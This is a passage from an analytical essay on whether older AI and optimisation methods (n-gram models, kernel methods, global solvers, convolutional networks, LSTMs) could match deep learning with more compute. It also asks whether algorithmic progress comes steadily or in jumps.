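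*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) extended the work and improved two of the hexagon results again. The table gives the best solver results on problems for which AlphaEvolve held the record.

| Problem | Goal | AlphaEvolve | Solver | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points in a plane | Smallest ratio of longest to shortest distance, squared | 12.88927 | 12.88924 | 0.0002% |
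| 14 points in space | The same | 4.16585 | 4.16578 | 0.002% |
| 32 circles in a square | Largest sum of radii | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | 0.06% |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | Smallest outer side | 3.93010 | 3.92451 | 0.14% |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon | Smallest outer side | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 0.007% |

The differences are tiny, so it is safer to call this a match than a defeat. AlphaEvolve can also improve on its results when it is run again. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a packing problem on which a brief further run "readily produced" a construction that beat newer bounds.

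The solvers needed little computing power. On one processor core, they typically came within 1% of the best known circle packings in a few seconds and of the best known polygon packings in about 18 minutes. These times exclude a preliminary search from random starting points, and the best results came from several runs of up to about four hours each. *EvoX* (2026) notes that DeepMind hasn't published how many rounds AlphaEvolve ran, so how much computing power it used is unknown.

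The solvers don't appear to have used AlphaEvolve's solutions. Berthold and colleagues wrote the circle model from textbook definitions. The hexagon model uses a standard result about systems of inequalities, which they think anyone with a graduate education in optimisation could apply. AlphaEvolve's contribution, as Berthold and colleagues acknowledge, was to draw attention to problems that optimisation researchers hadn't revisited for some time.

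The solvers are also newer than the comparison may suggest. Some of their main ideas date from the 1970s, but Berthold and colleagues write that general-purpose solvers couldn't handle such problems a decade ago. In INFORMS's *What GenAI Taught Us About the Future of Global Optimization* (2026), Timo Berthold and Imre Pólik report that their company, FICO, first released its global solver in 2022 and that it has since become 4.5 times as fast, or 17.8 times as fast on hard problems. FICO sells one of the two solvers in the study, and three of the other researchers work at the institute that develops the second. Anyone can check their results by verifying that the packings are valid. But the results show what current methods can do without neural networks, not what the solvers of 2010 would have done on a faster machine.

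The records were also fairly weak baselines. The follow-up study improved 22 records for packing polygons into polygons, and AlphaEvolve had set only two of them. The others came from a website where enthusiasts post their best arrangements, and the oldest had stood since 2002. The solver also improved a 1998 record for packing 11 cubes into a larger cube. If a standard tool can beat so many records, a new record is only modest evidence that the method behind it is powerful.

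AI-written programs may also contain old methods. *EvoX*, a system similar to AlphaEvolve, found a circle packing with a program that starts from a hexagonal grid and refines it with a conventional optimiser. In such cases, the language model selects the starting point and the tool, and the older method does the numerical work.

### Decision trees and neural networks on tables

Many practical predictions start from a table with one row for each customer or patient and one column for each fact about them. For years, the standard method for such data was boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular versions. This older kind of method stayed competitive on tables long after deep networks had become the main method for image recognition.

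*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51 for its comparison of 16 methods. It rejected many of the others because they were duplicates, too small, or not really prediction problems on tables. It tuned most of the methods the same way, trying one default setting and 200 random ones, with a limit of one hour per setting on each training split.

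Once tuned, and with predictions averaged over several settings, the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees. On smaller datasets, tabular foundation models did best, even without tuning. These are networks trained in advance on many other tables. Given a new table, they use the rows with known answers to predict the missing answers, without further training. In 2025 these models had strict size limits. TabPFNv2, for example, accepted at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns.

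Foundation models have since taken a clear lead. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that its strongest version beat every method outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena, including tuned and combined ones. Under the usual Elo formula, a 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. By September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), all of TabArena's top ten were either foundation models with default settings or automated systems that tune and combine several models.

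These reports come from TabPFN's own developers, but other comparisons have found similar results. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, the strongest conventional method in its tests. TabPFN-3 did better on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default, and on six of seven for predicting how much lenders lose when they do. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, and XGBoost averaged 0.828. The difference of 0.026 has a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.047, so it is probably real but not large.

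Boosted trees therefore no longer match the best neural methods on small and medium-sized tables, though they come close without using any insight from those methods. TabPFN-3.5's published speed comparison includes the time for fitting and predicting on each table but not the developers' earlier training of the model, which took a lot of compute but is shared across users. TabArena's original test excludes tables with more than 250,000 training rows and data in which the order of events matters, so it doesn't show which method is better in those cases.

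### Mathematical proofs outside geometry

Nobody appears to have tried to use methods from before deep learning to reproduce the non-geometry proofs that AI systems found in 2025 and 2026. The closest attempt is the AlphaEvolve comparison, which concerns examples rather than proofs. A good packing shows that an arrangement is possible but doesn't prove that no better one exists. For 32 circles, the solver's packing has radii that sum to 2.94, while a simple argument from the area of the square shows only that the sum can't exceed 3.19.

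Conventional solvers can sometimes close such a gap. The Heilbronn problem asks how to place points in a square so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. *From Computational Certification to Exact Coordinates* describes a solver that found the best arrangement of nine points, to within a small tolerance, in 15 minutes on a desktop computer. The result covers all possible arrangements, but it doesn't reproduce an AI proof.

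Older methods do well in geometry and packing partly because these problems have a fixed form. Wu's method can in principle handle any theorem whose assumptions and conclusion are algebraic equations. A packing problem has a fixed number of coordinates, and a computer can score any arrangement immediately. But packing problems soon become difficult as they get larger, because the number of pairs that must not overlap grows with the square of the number of objects, from 496 for 32 circles to almost 500,000 for 1,000. AlphaEvolve's developers studied the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size. Berthold and colleagues say their solvers are poorly suited to this problem because of the growth in pairs.

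A proof in another field may depend on a new definition or an intermediate theorem that nobody has stated, and there is no fixed list of candidates to search. Older methods are therefore unlikely to have found the recent proofs with a practical amount of compute. This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but researchers could test it by giving an older theorem prover the same formal statements and as much compute as the AI systems used.

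## Testing earlier methods on images and language

Deep learning became well known for recognising images and modelling language. The methods it replaced still work, and researchers have run some of them on far more data than their inventors had.

### How a model counts word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. For decades the standard language model was a table of n-gram counts, which estimates the next word from the last n − 1 words:

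P(next word) = count(last n − 1 words, then that word) / count(last n − 1 words)

A 5-gram model therefore looks at four words of context. In a patent application, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2008), engineers at Google illustrate the counting with three short sentences: "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". Together they contain ten words and three sentence endings, for a total of 13 tokens. The pair "a rose" occurs four times, once before "is" and three times at the end of a sentence, so a 3-gram model gives "is" a probability of 1/4 after "a rose".

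Suppose we test the 4-gram version of this model on "is a rose a rose". The words "is a rose" occur twice in the training text, but "a" never follows them, so the model assigns it a probability of zero. This makes the probability of the whole sentence zero and the perplexity infinite, even though the sentence is a grammatical question.

The usual remedy is to back off, or drop the earliest word of the context and look again. Here "a rose a" and "rose a" are also missing, which leaves only the frequency of "a" alone, 4/13. A method called Stupid Backoff multiplies the result by a fixed penalty, such as 0.4, for each word dropped, which gives 0.4³ × 4/13, or about 0.02. Kneser-Ney smoothing, from 1995, subtracts a little from every count and gives the freed probability to shorter sequences. When it falls back on those, it gives more probability to words that follow many different words. "Francisco"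 is common in news text but nearly always follows "San", so it gets a low probability elsewhere.

### Why most long sequences are new

A vocabulary of 800,000 words allows about 3 × 10²⁹ five-word sequences. Most of them are nonsense, so a better measure is how often real text repeats. Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, counted how many sequences in a test text had already occurred in a million words of training text:

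| Length of sequence | Already seen |
|---|---|
| 1 word | 100% |
| 2 words | 81% |
| 3 words | 42% |
| 4 words | 18% |
| 5 words | 8.6% |
| 9 words | 2.0% |

The 100% figure is partly an artefact, because the researchers replaced all rare words with one "unknown" marker. At five words, the model has to back off to a shorter sequence more than nine times in ten.

N-gram models improve with more training text. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained them on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion different n-grams. They introduced a method called Stupid Backoff because it takes little computation at that size, and found that it approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the amount of text grew. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on n. To predict a word, their model finds the longest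 run of words immediately before it that also appears in the training text, then counts which words followed that run.

A table of every run of words in the text would be impossibly large, so "Infini-gram: Scaling Unbounded n-gram Language Models to a Trillion Tokens" used a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that begin there. All copies of a phrase sit next to one another in the list, so a computer can count them by finding the first and the last. Building the list for 1.4 trillion tokens took two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. The paper's combined lists cover 5 trillion tokens.

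In tests with 360 billion tokens of training text, the longest matching run had a median length of six tokens. In the million-word experiment, the median was two words. Using 360,000 times as much text lengthened the typical match by about four tokens, so each extra token required roughly 25 times as much text. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and Liu and colleagues' tokens are often only parts of words, which overstates the gain. But adding more text clearly can't extend a count table's context from a few words to a few pages.

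### Count tables against neural networks

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) compared old and new methods trained on the same 0.8 billion words of mostly news text. The table adds two later results on the same benchmark. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

| Model | Year of result | Perplexity | Loss |
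|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, Stupid Backoff | 2013 | 87.9 | 4.48 |
| 5-gram, Kneser-Ney | 2013 | 67.6 | 4.21 |
| Skip-grams | 2014 | 52.9 | 3.97 |
| Recurrent network with 9-gram features | 2013 | 51.3 | 3.94 |
| Large LSTM | 2016 | 30.0 | 3.40 |

In 2013 the best neural entry beat Kneser-Ney by a moderate margin and used about 19 times as many processor-hours. It was a hybrid that ran a model based on word sequences alongside the network.

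The skip-gram result is the best evidence that researchers gave up on count-based language models too early. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba, 2014) describes a model that counts word sequences with a gap in them. To predict "dog" in "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", it can use "brown", skip two words, and use "over the lazy". The full sequence need not have appeared in the training data, so the model can use more distant words. A simple learning procedure, without any hidden layers, sets the weight given to each count. The model closed almost nine tenths of the gap in loss between Kneser-Ney and the recurrent network, and training took a tenth of the time.

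Two years later, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) tested LSTMs of several sizes in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. An LSTM with 512 units scored 54.1, slightly worse than the skip-gram model. The score improved to 48.2 with 1,024 units and 43.7 with 2,048. Their best single model scored 30.0 after three weeks of training on 32 graphics chips, with about a thirtieth as many parameters as the skip-gram model. The first three scores come close to isolating the effect of size, but the best model also had newer components, such as a small network that processes the spelling of each word. The best model's advantage over Kneser-Ney was largest on rare words, for which a count table has the fewest examples.

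Count tables gained much less from a longer context. When Shazeer and colleagues lengthened the sequences in Kneser-Ney from five words to six, seven and eight, perplexity fell from 67.6 to 64.3, 63.2 and 62.9. Katz smoothing, a method from 1987, got worse with sequences longer than five words.

To find the source of the network's advantage, Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio restricted an LSTM to short contexts. With four words of context, it scored 70 on the billion-word benchmark (lower is better), no better than Kneser-Ney's 68. With eight words it scored 54, and with twelve it scored 49, about the same as an unrestricted LSTM. On the million-word text, however, the LSTM was far ahead even with four words, scoring about 105 against Kneser-Ney's 143. So with more data, Kneser-Ney's counting method did match a neural network at short range. The benchmark can't measure any advantage from context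 beyond a single sentence, because its sentences are shuffled.

### When more text favoured the old method

In one comparison, more data put the count table ahead. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, reports perplexities for models trained on Google search queries:

| Model | 10 billion words | 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| 6-gram, Kneser-Ney | 114.5 | 87.9 |
| Recurrent network | 111.1 | 101.0 |

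The count table grew from 4.1 to 24.5 billion parameters as the training text increased, while the network stayed at 4.1 billion. The network probably ran out of capacity, so the result is weak evidence about a network that grows with its data. Queries also suit a 6-gram model, because many are no longer than its context.

From these figures we can roughly estimate how much text a count table would need to match the LSTM of 2016. Ten times as much text lowered Kneser-Ney's loss by ln(114.5/87.9), or 0.26. To lower its perplexity on news text from 67.6 to 30.0, its loss would have to fall by 0.81. At the same rate, that takes about 1,200 times as much text, or roughly a trillion words, which Google had in 2007. But the rate comes from short queries, and the gain would probably level off sooner on full sentences because a six-word window leaves out so much of each one. The estimate also covers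 only matching the LSTM of 2016, which was trained on less than a billion words.

### What unlimited n-grams can and can't predict

Liu and colleagues' model correctly predicts the next token of human text 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model trained on the same text. When at least 15 preceding tokens match a passage in its training text, it is right more than 75% of the time. It is good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts, such as whose name should come next.

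The model still assigns a probability of zero to many words that do occur. For more than half of the tokens, the training text contains only one continuation, and the model gives it a probability of one. That continuation is wrong for about a quarter of these tokens, so at least one token in eight gets a probability of zero. The model's perplexity on its own is therefore infinite, and Liu and colleagues report perplexity only for mixtures with neural models.

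Adding the n-gram model to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters gives a perplexity of 4.42, better than the 4.65 of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters alone. As with the n-gram hints in the nanoGPT speedrun, an old method with a lot of text can greatly reduce the compute a neural model needs to reach a given perplexity. But the lower perplexity did not lead to better writing. When Liu and colleagues used such mixtures to generate text, the n-gram part sometimes proposed an irrelevant word and the model went off topic.

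### Hand-designed features for photographs

Before 2012, the leading image classifiers worked in stages that people had designed. One typical stage was SIFT, which describes a small patch of an image by the directions of its edges. It divides the patch into a grid of 16 cells and measures the strength of edges in eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers. Another stage summarises thousands of these patches as one long list of numbers for the whole image. A support vector machine then learns from labelled examples which lists belong to which category.

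The annual ImageNet contest scored programs by how often the correct label was missing from their five best guesses. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, both from systems of this kind. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with AlexNet at 15.3%, and the runner-up scored 26.2%. Their entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images. A single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of about 18%, still around eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

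Entrants in the 2012 ImageNet contest didn't all use the same amount of compute. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics chips, and its rivals might have done better with more patches from each image or longer summaries of them. Nobody appears to have rerun the 2011 winner with as much compute as a modern training run uses, so AlexNet's winning margin shows only which method was better with the machines and engineering of 2012.

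CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, provides better evidence about scale. In 2011 Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng cut small patches from the images, grouped similar ones into clusters, and described each image by how closely its parts resembled each cluster. A linear classifier then used these descriptions to assign each image to a category. With 4,000 clusters it got 79.6% right, which beat the multi-layer networks of the time. In 2018 Benjamin Recht and colleagues used a closely related method with 256,000 randomly chosen patches and reached about 85%.

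That is a gain of roughly six percentage points from six doublings, though some of it came from adding mirrored images. If each further doubling also added a point, matching the 95% that good convolutional networks had reached by 2016 would take another ten doublings, to about 260 million features. This assumption is generous, since the last few points are usually the hardest to gain.

### The cost of comparing every pair of images

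Kernel methods, which include many support vector machines, classify a new example by its similarity to the training examples. A function k(x, y), the kernel, measures how similar two examples are, and the prediction is a weighted sum:

f(x) = α₁ k(x, x₁) + α₂ k(x, x₂) + … + αₙ k(x, xₙ)

To find the weights α exactly in kernel regression with n training images, one fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair of images and then solves n equations in n unknowns. The standard method for solving them takes about n³/3 operations, so doubling the number of images multiplies the number of operations by eight.

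| Training images | Entries in the table | Memory, at 8 bytes each | Operations to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 20 GB | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 8 TB | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 8 million TB | 3 × 10²⁶ |

For a million images, a PC from 2000 performing a billion operations per second would need more than ten years. A modern data-centre chip performing 5 × 10¹³ operations per second would need about two hours, although the table would fill the memory of around a hundred such chips. The calculation takes about as much compute as training AlexNet did. The cubic growth in compute was therefore a good reason to avoid exact kernel methods in 2000, but it no longer is for a collection the size of ImageNet. For a billion images, the calculation is still impractical, even without counting the compute needed to fill in the table.

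Faster computers have let researchers test how well kernel methods do. In 2019 Zhiyuan Li, Ruosong Wang and colleagues reached 89% on CIFAR-10 with a kernel, about the same as an AlexNet-style network. In 2023 Ben Adlam, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues reached 91.2% by adding altered copies of the training images, for a total of a million, and using an approximate solver that improves its answer in steps. Both teams derived their kernels from the mathematics of very wide neural networks, which nobody in 2000 would have known to do. Computers at that time also couldn't have run the kernels at this scale.

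### A digit reader from 1989

Old neural networks are a separate case, because they learn their own features. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a workstation. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. He added newer techniques one after another and counted the mistakes on about 2,000 test digits.

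| Version | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| 1989 recipe | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error for training | 87 |
| And the AdamW optimiser | 72 |
| And slightly shifted copies of the images | 43 |
| And dropout with a simpler formula for each unit's output | 32 |
| 1989 recipe with 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 | 54 |
| All the newer techniques with 50,000 images | 24 |

Later insights cut the number of mistakes by 61%, more data alone cut it by 34%, and the two together cut it by 71%. With so few mistakes, a difference of five or ten may be chance, so the rise from 82 to 87 mistakes means little.

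Karpathy found that using more compute to train the 1989 recipe for more passes over the same images brought no substantial improvement. The newer version used nearly four times as many passes, but it could benefit from them because the shifted images and dropout stopped it from memorising its examples. Karpathy didn't try a larger version of the old network, which he expected would do better but would also need later methods to keep its training stable.

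### Retrained convolutional networks

LeCun's network was convolutional, meaning it slid small learned filters across an image to detect the same pattern anywhere. Convolutional networks led image recognition until about 2020, when vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image like words in a sentence, began to beat them. Several teams then asked whether convolutional networks had fallen behind because of their design or only because of how people had trained them.

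In 2021, Irwan Bello and colleagues retrained ResNet-200, a larger version of a 2015 design. In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues retrained ResNet-50, then redesigned it step by step. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs for which each model's top prediction was correct.

| Starting network | Older training | Modern training | Modern training and design changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200 | 79.0% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
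| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 78.8% | 82.0% |

A vision Transformer that used about as much computation as the redesigned ResNet-50 scored 81.3%. Better training accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain for the larger ResNet and a little under half for the smaller one.

As with the digit reader, extra compute helped only when combined with later insights. When Bello and colleagues trained ResNet-200 for 350 passes instead of 90, accuracy fell by half a point. Longer training improved accuracy only after they added methods that prevent memorisation. Liu and colleagues also took some of their design changes, such as larger filters and fewer rescaling steps, directly from Transformers.

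The result also holds at a much larger scale. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks designed in 2021 on about four billion images. After further training on ImageNet, the best one scored 90.4%, similar to vision Transformers trained with comparable compute. For images, therefore, Transformers have little or no advantage over well-trained convolutional networks.

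### A new LSTM

The LSTM has had a similar revival. Gundlach and colleagues found that the old version fell further behind the Transformer as compute grew. In 2024 a group led by Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, introduced xLSTM, which replaces the network's short list of stored numbers with a larger grid and changes the rules for updating it. In 2025 Maximilian Beck and others in the group compared how xLSTMs and Transformers scale, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTMs reached a lower loss for the same compute. Their advantage grew with the length of the text, because a Transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, while an xLSTM does a fixed amount of work per token.

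The group has an interest in the design's success, so its tuning may have favoured the xLSTM. Even so, recurrent networks evidently had more potential than the curves for the old LSTM suggest, though compute alone wasn't enough to realise it. The xLSTM stores information under "keys" and retrieves it with "queries", much as a Transformer does, and its main version drops a feature of the old LSTM that prevented it from processing a passage in parallel. Under Wentworth's rule, these changes make it a new method.

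### Neglect or a limit to scaling

One common explanation for why older methods fell behind is that they stop improving even with more compute. Another is that researchers lost interest in them and never tuned them as thoroughly as newer methods.

Beren Millidge argues in an essay that there is a limit to rule-based AI, which he defines broadly as AI that relies on human effort to build the system, whether by writing rules, collecting facts or designing features. As in his account of training data, the patterns left to learn become ever rarer, so each further reduction in error takes much more work than the last. If the remaining error falls as the 0.1 power of effort, for example, halving it takes 1,024 times as much effort. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, it will buy 1,024 times as much in about 26 years, but a team of ten feature designers would have to grow to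 more than 10,000 people. Millidge thinks rules were the right choice when computing was expensive, and lost as it became cheap.

This argument is persuasive for SIFT and for hand-written rules. It doesn't explain the limits of n-grams or kernel methods, since the computer does nearly all the work in both. Those limits come from the form of the methods, because a count table learns almost nothing from one sequence about others with a similar meaning, and an exact kernel method must compare every pair of examples. Millidge also points out that most neural networks of the 1980s failed to scale, so learning from data didn't guarantee success.

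The evidence that researchers neglected an older method is strongest for convolutional networks, where a better training recipe closed much of the gap with newer models. The skip-gram model is another good example, as are the weak baselines in geometry and recommendation. N-grams as a whole are harder to call neglected, because researchers had refined them for decades and Noam Shazeer worked on both the skip-gram model and the large LSTM that overtook it. The published results don't show whether he and his colleagues dropped count-based models because they saw that the LSTM kept improving with size or because they found it more exciting.

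An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying tuning and scale independently. For language, researchers would choose a count-based model with skip-grams, an LSTM and a Transformer, and set a cut-off date for the ideas each may use. They would train each model on several amounts of text, from 100 million to a trillion words, and make it larger as the text increases. At each amount, they would train one version with default settings and another tuned with a fixed number of trials and hours of engineering, the same for all three methods. People who believe in an older method should be the ones to tune it.

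If older methods lag mainly because researchers neglected them, the tuned count-based model should stay within a roughly constant factor of the neural networks' compute as the text grows. If the method itself is the limit, tuning will lower the model's curve at first, but the curve will still flatten while the neural networks' curves keep falling. Testing several levels of tuning would show whether more effort changes the slope or only the starting point. The same plan would work for images, using Coates, Lee and Ng's patches on ImageNet. It would also need to record the hours people spend working on SIFT-style features, since Millidge's argument is about human effort.

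The count-based half would be fairly cheap. The Kneser-Ney model on the billion-word benchmark took 300 processor-hours, so a trillion words would take about 360,000 processor-hours if processing time grows in proportion to the amount of text. At five cents an hour, that would cost $18,000. Tuning would multiply that cost, but researchers could do most of it on the smaller amounts of text.

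## Deciding whether progress was steady or came in jumps

On a logarithmic scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for about 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023. But Ho and colleagues found that a constant yearly rate of progress fit almost the same period well. Progress can therefore look like a large jump or a steady climb, depending on what researchers measure.

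### Sizes of gains and departures from trend

One way to tell whether progress was steady is to measure each improvement's gain on a logarithmic scale and calculate what share of the total came from the largest few. Progress was steady if a hundred improvements each supplied about 1% of the total, but it came in a jump if one improvement supplied most of it, even if the curve looks smooth.

Another test ignores causes and compares a new result with the earlier trend:

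jump in years = log(actual performance / performance the trend predicted) / log(old yearly rate)

If a program has become 3 times as fast each year, and a new version is 9 times as fast as the trend predicted, it has jumped log 9 / log 3 = 2 years ahead. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, applied this method to the history of technology. By 2020 it had found ten events that put some metric more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead in energy released per kilogram of explosive.

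A lasting change of pace is different from a jump. If the yearly rate of progress doubles on a logarithmic scale, the field is one year ahead of the old trend after one year and two years ahead after two. If the field instead makes a single jump worth one year of progress, it stays one year ahead. A researcher needs several results from after the change to tell the two apart.

The trend test also needs a reliable earlier rate, which language modelling lacks. In small models, replacing the LSTM with the original Transformer design cut the compute needed about sixfold. If efficiency doubles each year, that is a jump of 2.6 years. Gundlach and colleagues' total implies roughly that rate, but it includes the Transformer's gain. The other changes they counted improved efficiency by only about 1.23 times a year, which would make the same gain a jump of nearly nine years. The rest of the Transformer's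 advantage appeared gradually, as developers used more compute, so it would look like part of the trend.

### How unequal gains make a straight line

Amodei's compute multipliers, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, range from frequent ones of about 1.2 to rare ones of about 10, but he doesn't say how many there are of each size. The counts below are invented so that a company's multipliers combine to roughly his figure of a fourfold gain per year over five years.

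| Size of gain | Number in five years | Combined gain | Share of logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 | 10.7 | 35% |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 34% |
| All | 17 | 856 | 100% |

The 17 gains together come to about 3.9 times a year, and one of them supplies a third of that. A month-by-month plot of this company's progress would therefore show a large step, which a comparison of only the first and last years would hide.

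Averaging over companies or problems makes jumps even harder to see. Suppose four laboratories each make the same four gains in four years, of 10, 2, 1.2 and 1.2 times, but in different orders. The table shows each laboratory's cumulative gain. The last column is the geometric mean, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic chart.

| Year | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
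| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 12 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.9 | 14.4 | 24 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 |

The average rose by a factor of 2.3 every year, although no laboratory's progress was close to steady. Lab B, for example, gained less than threefold in three years and then tenfold in one.

Real gains don't come in such a regular order, but if a hundred independent problems each received one of these four gains at random every year, the average yearly gain would be between about 2.1 and 2.5 roughly two thirds of the time, so the line would vary slightly but still look straight.

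This smoothing works only if the gains are independent. An idea that helps every problem in the same year, or that every laboratory adopts at once, produces a step in the average too. The frontier is also less smooth than the average. In the table, the best laboratory's gain jumps from 10 to 20 in the first year, then rises more slowly to 24 and 28.8. A constant rate fitted to hundreds of models from many developers is therefore weak evidence that the next leading model will arrive on schedule.

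### Solvers, factoring and textbook algorithms

Mixed-integer programming, which solves planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, has a long record of both steady progress and a jump. Grötschel and Nešetřil (2023), in *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, chart two leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, whose software became 3.5 million times faster between 1990 and 2019, not counting faster hardware. That is 21.7 doublings in 29 years, or one every 16 months on average.

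One new version brought an almost tenfold speed-up. At the average pace, a tenfold gain takes about four and a half years, so if versions came out a year apart, this one was roughly three and a half years ahead of the trend. It accounted for about 15% of the whole period's gain, measured on a log scale.

The version introduced cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. For example, 2x ≤ 3 allows x to be 1.5, but if x must be a whole number, the solver can tighten this to x ≤ 1. Ralph Gomory had published a general way to generate such constraints in 1958, and the new version included a new implementation of his method. The chart labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The sudden gain came from an idea about four decades old, together with various supporting features.

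The pace also varied a good deal around the average. A doubling every 16 months would make solvers almost 20,000 times faster in 19 years, but Koch and colleagues measured a speedup of only 50 times between 2001 and 2020. Their figure leaves out problems that the old solvers couldn't finish, which explains part of the difference. Progress may also have been faster in the 1990s, when the backlog was larger.

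Grace's 2013 review of six areas of computing found that improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone of handicap a year for three decades. The largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. These gains came partly from faster hardware, which also improved smoothly, so they can't show that the algorithms improved smoothly.

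Factoring shows how a new algorithm can arrive without a visible jump. In 1994 a team used a method called the quadratic sieve to factor a 129-digit number that *Scientific American* had published as a challenge in 1977. Two years later another team used the number field sieve to factor a 130-digit number. The number field sieve is slower on small numbers and faster on large ones. People adopted it near the size at which the two methods were equally fast, so the benefit came later, as the numbers grew. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM is similar.

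Progress on individual textbook algorithms looks much less smooth. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to change what people could use them for. One well-known large improvement was in finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. In 1977 researchers went from the obvious method to the best possible one in three steps. The table gives the approximate number of operations for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors.

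| Method | Operations | Gain over previous method |
|---|---|---|
| Add up every possible stretch | 10¹⁸ | |
| Reuse earlier sums | 10¹² | 1,000,000 |
| Split the list in half repeatedly | 2 × 10⁷ | 50,000 |
| Go through the list once | 10⁶ | 20 |

Progress then stopped, because any method has to read every number at least once. Large jumps followed by decades without improvement are common when a problem has an exact mathematical form. Solvers and chess engines combine many algorithms and heuristics, and researchers rate them on many problems or games, so their records average over many more components and tests.

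### Many small contributions or a few deep insights

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson argued that innovation, including in AI, comes mostly from many small contributions. He expected much of the progress to come from applying old methods with better hardware and more accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights would matter most, so one project might suddenly pull far ahead of the others.

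The start of the deep-learning boom fits Hanson's view quite well. AlexNet combined three existing techniques (convolution, the standard training procedure for neural networks, and a simple formula for each unit's output) and was trained on graphics chips with a large collection of labelled images. Later gains from better data also came more from accumulation than from insight. However, Hanson was sympathetic to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand, whereas today's models get their knowledge from text.

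The phrase "old methods applied harder" accurately describes progress in neural networks in general, but not in specific older methods. Longer training alone made an older image network slightly less accurate, and tables of word counts had limits that no practical amount of text would remove.

The Transformer is the best evidence for Yudkowsky, since one design accounts for most of the measured gain in language modelling. A defender of Hanson can reply that the design combined recent parts, including attention for translation (introduced in 2014), shortcuts between layers (2015) and layer normalisation (2016). Its advantage was also modest at first, and the rest came from much larger computers. Well-trained convolutional networks and the new xLSTM have since matched Transformers in some comparisons, which suggests that there was more than one way to get similar results.

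But those rivals caught up partly by borrowing from the Transformer, as one would expect if its ideas were what mattered. Yudkowsky also argues that a smooth fall in loss is little help in predicting when particular abilities will appear. Steady progress on the steps of a task can look like a jump to somebody who needs the whole task done. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% and then to 99% raises the success rate on the whole task from 12% to 36% and then to 82%.

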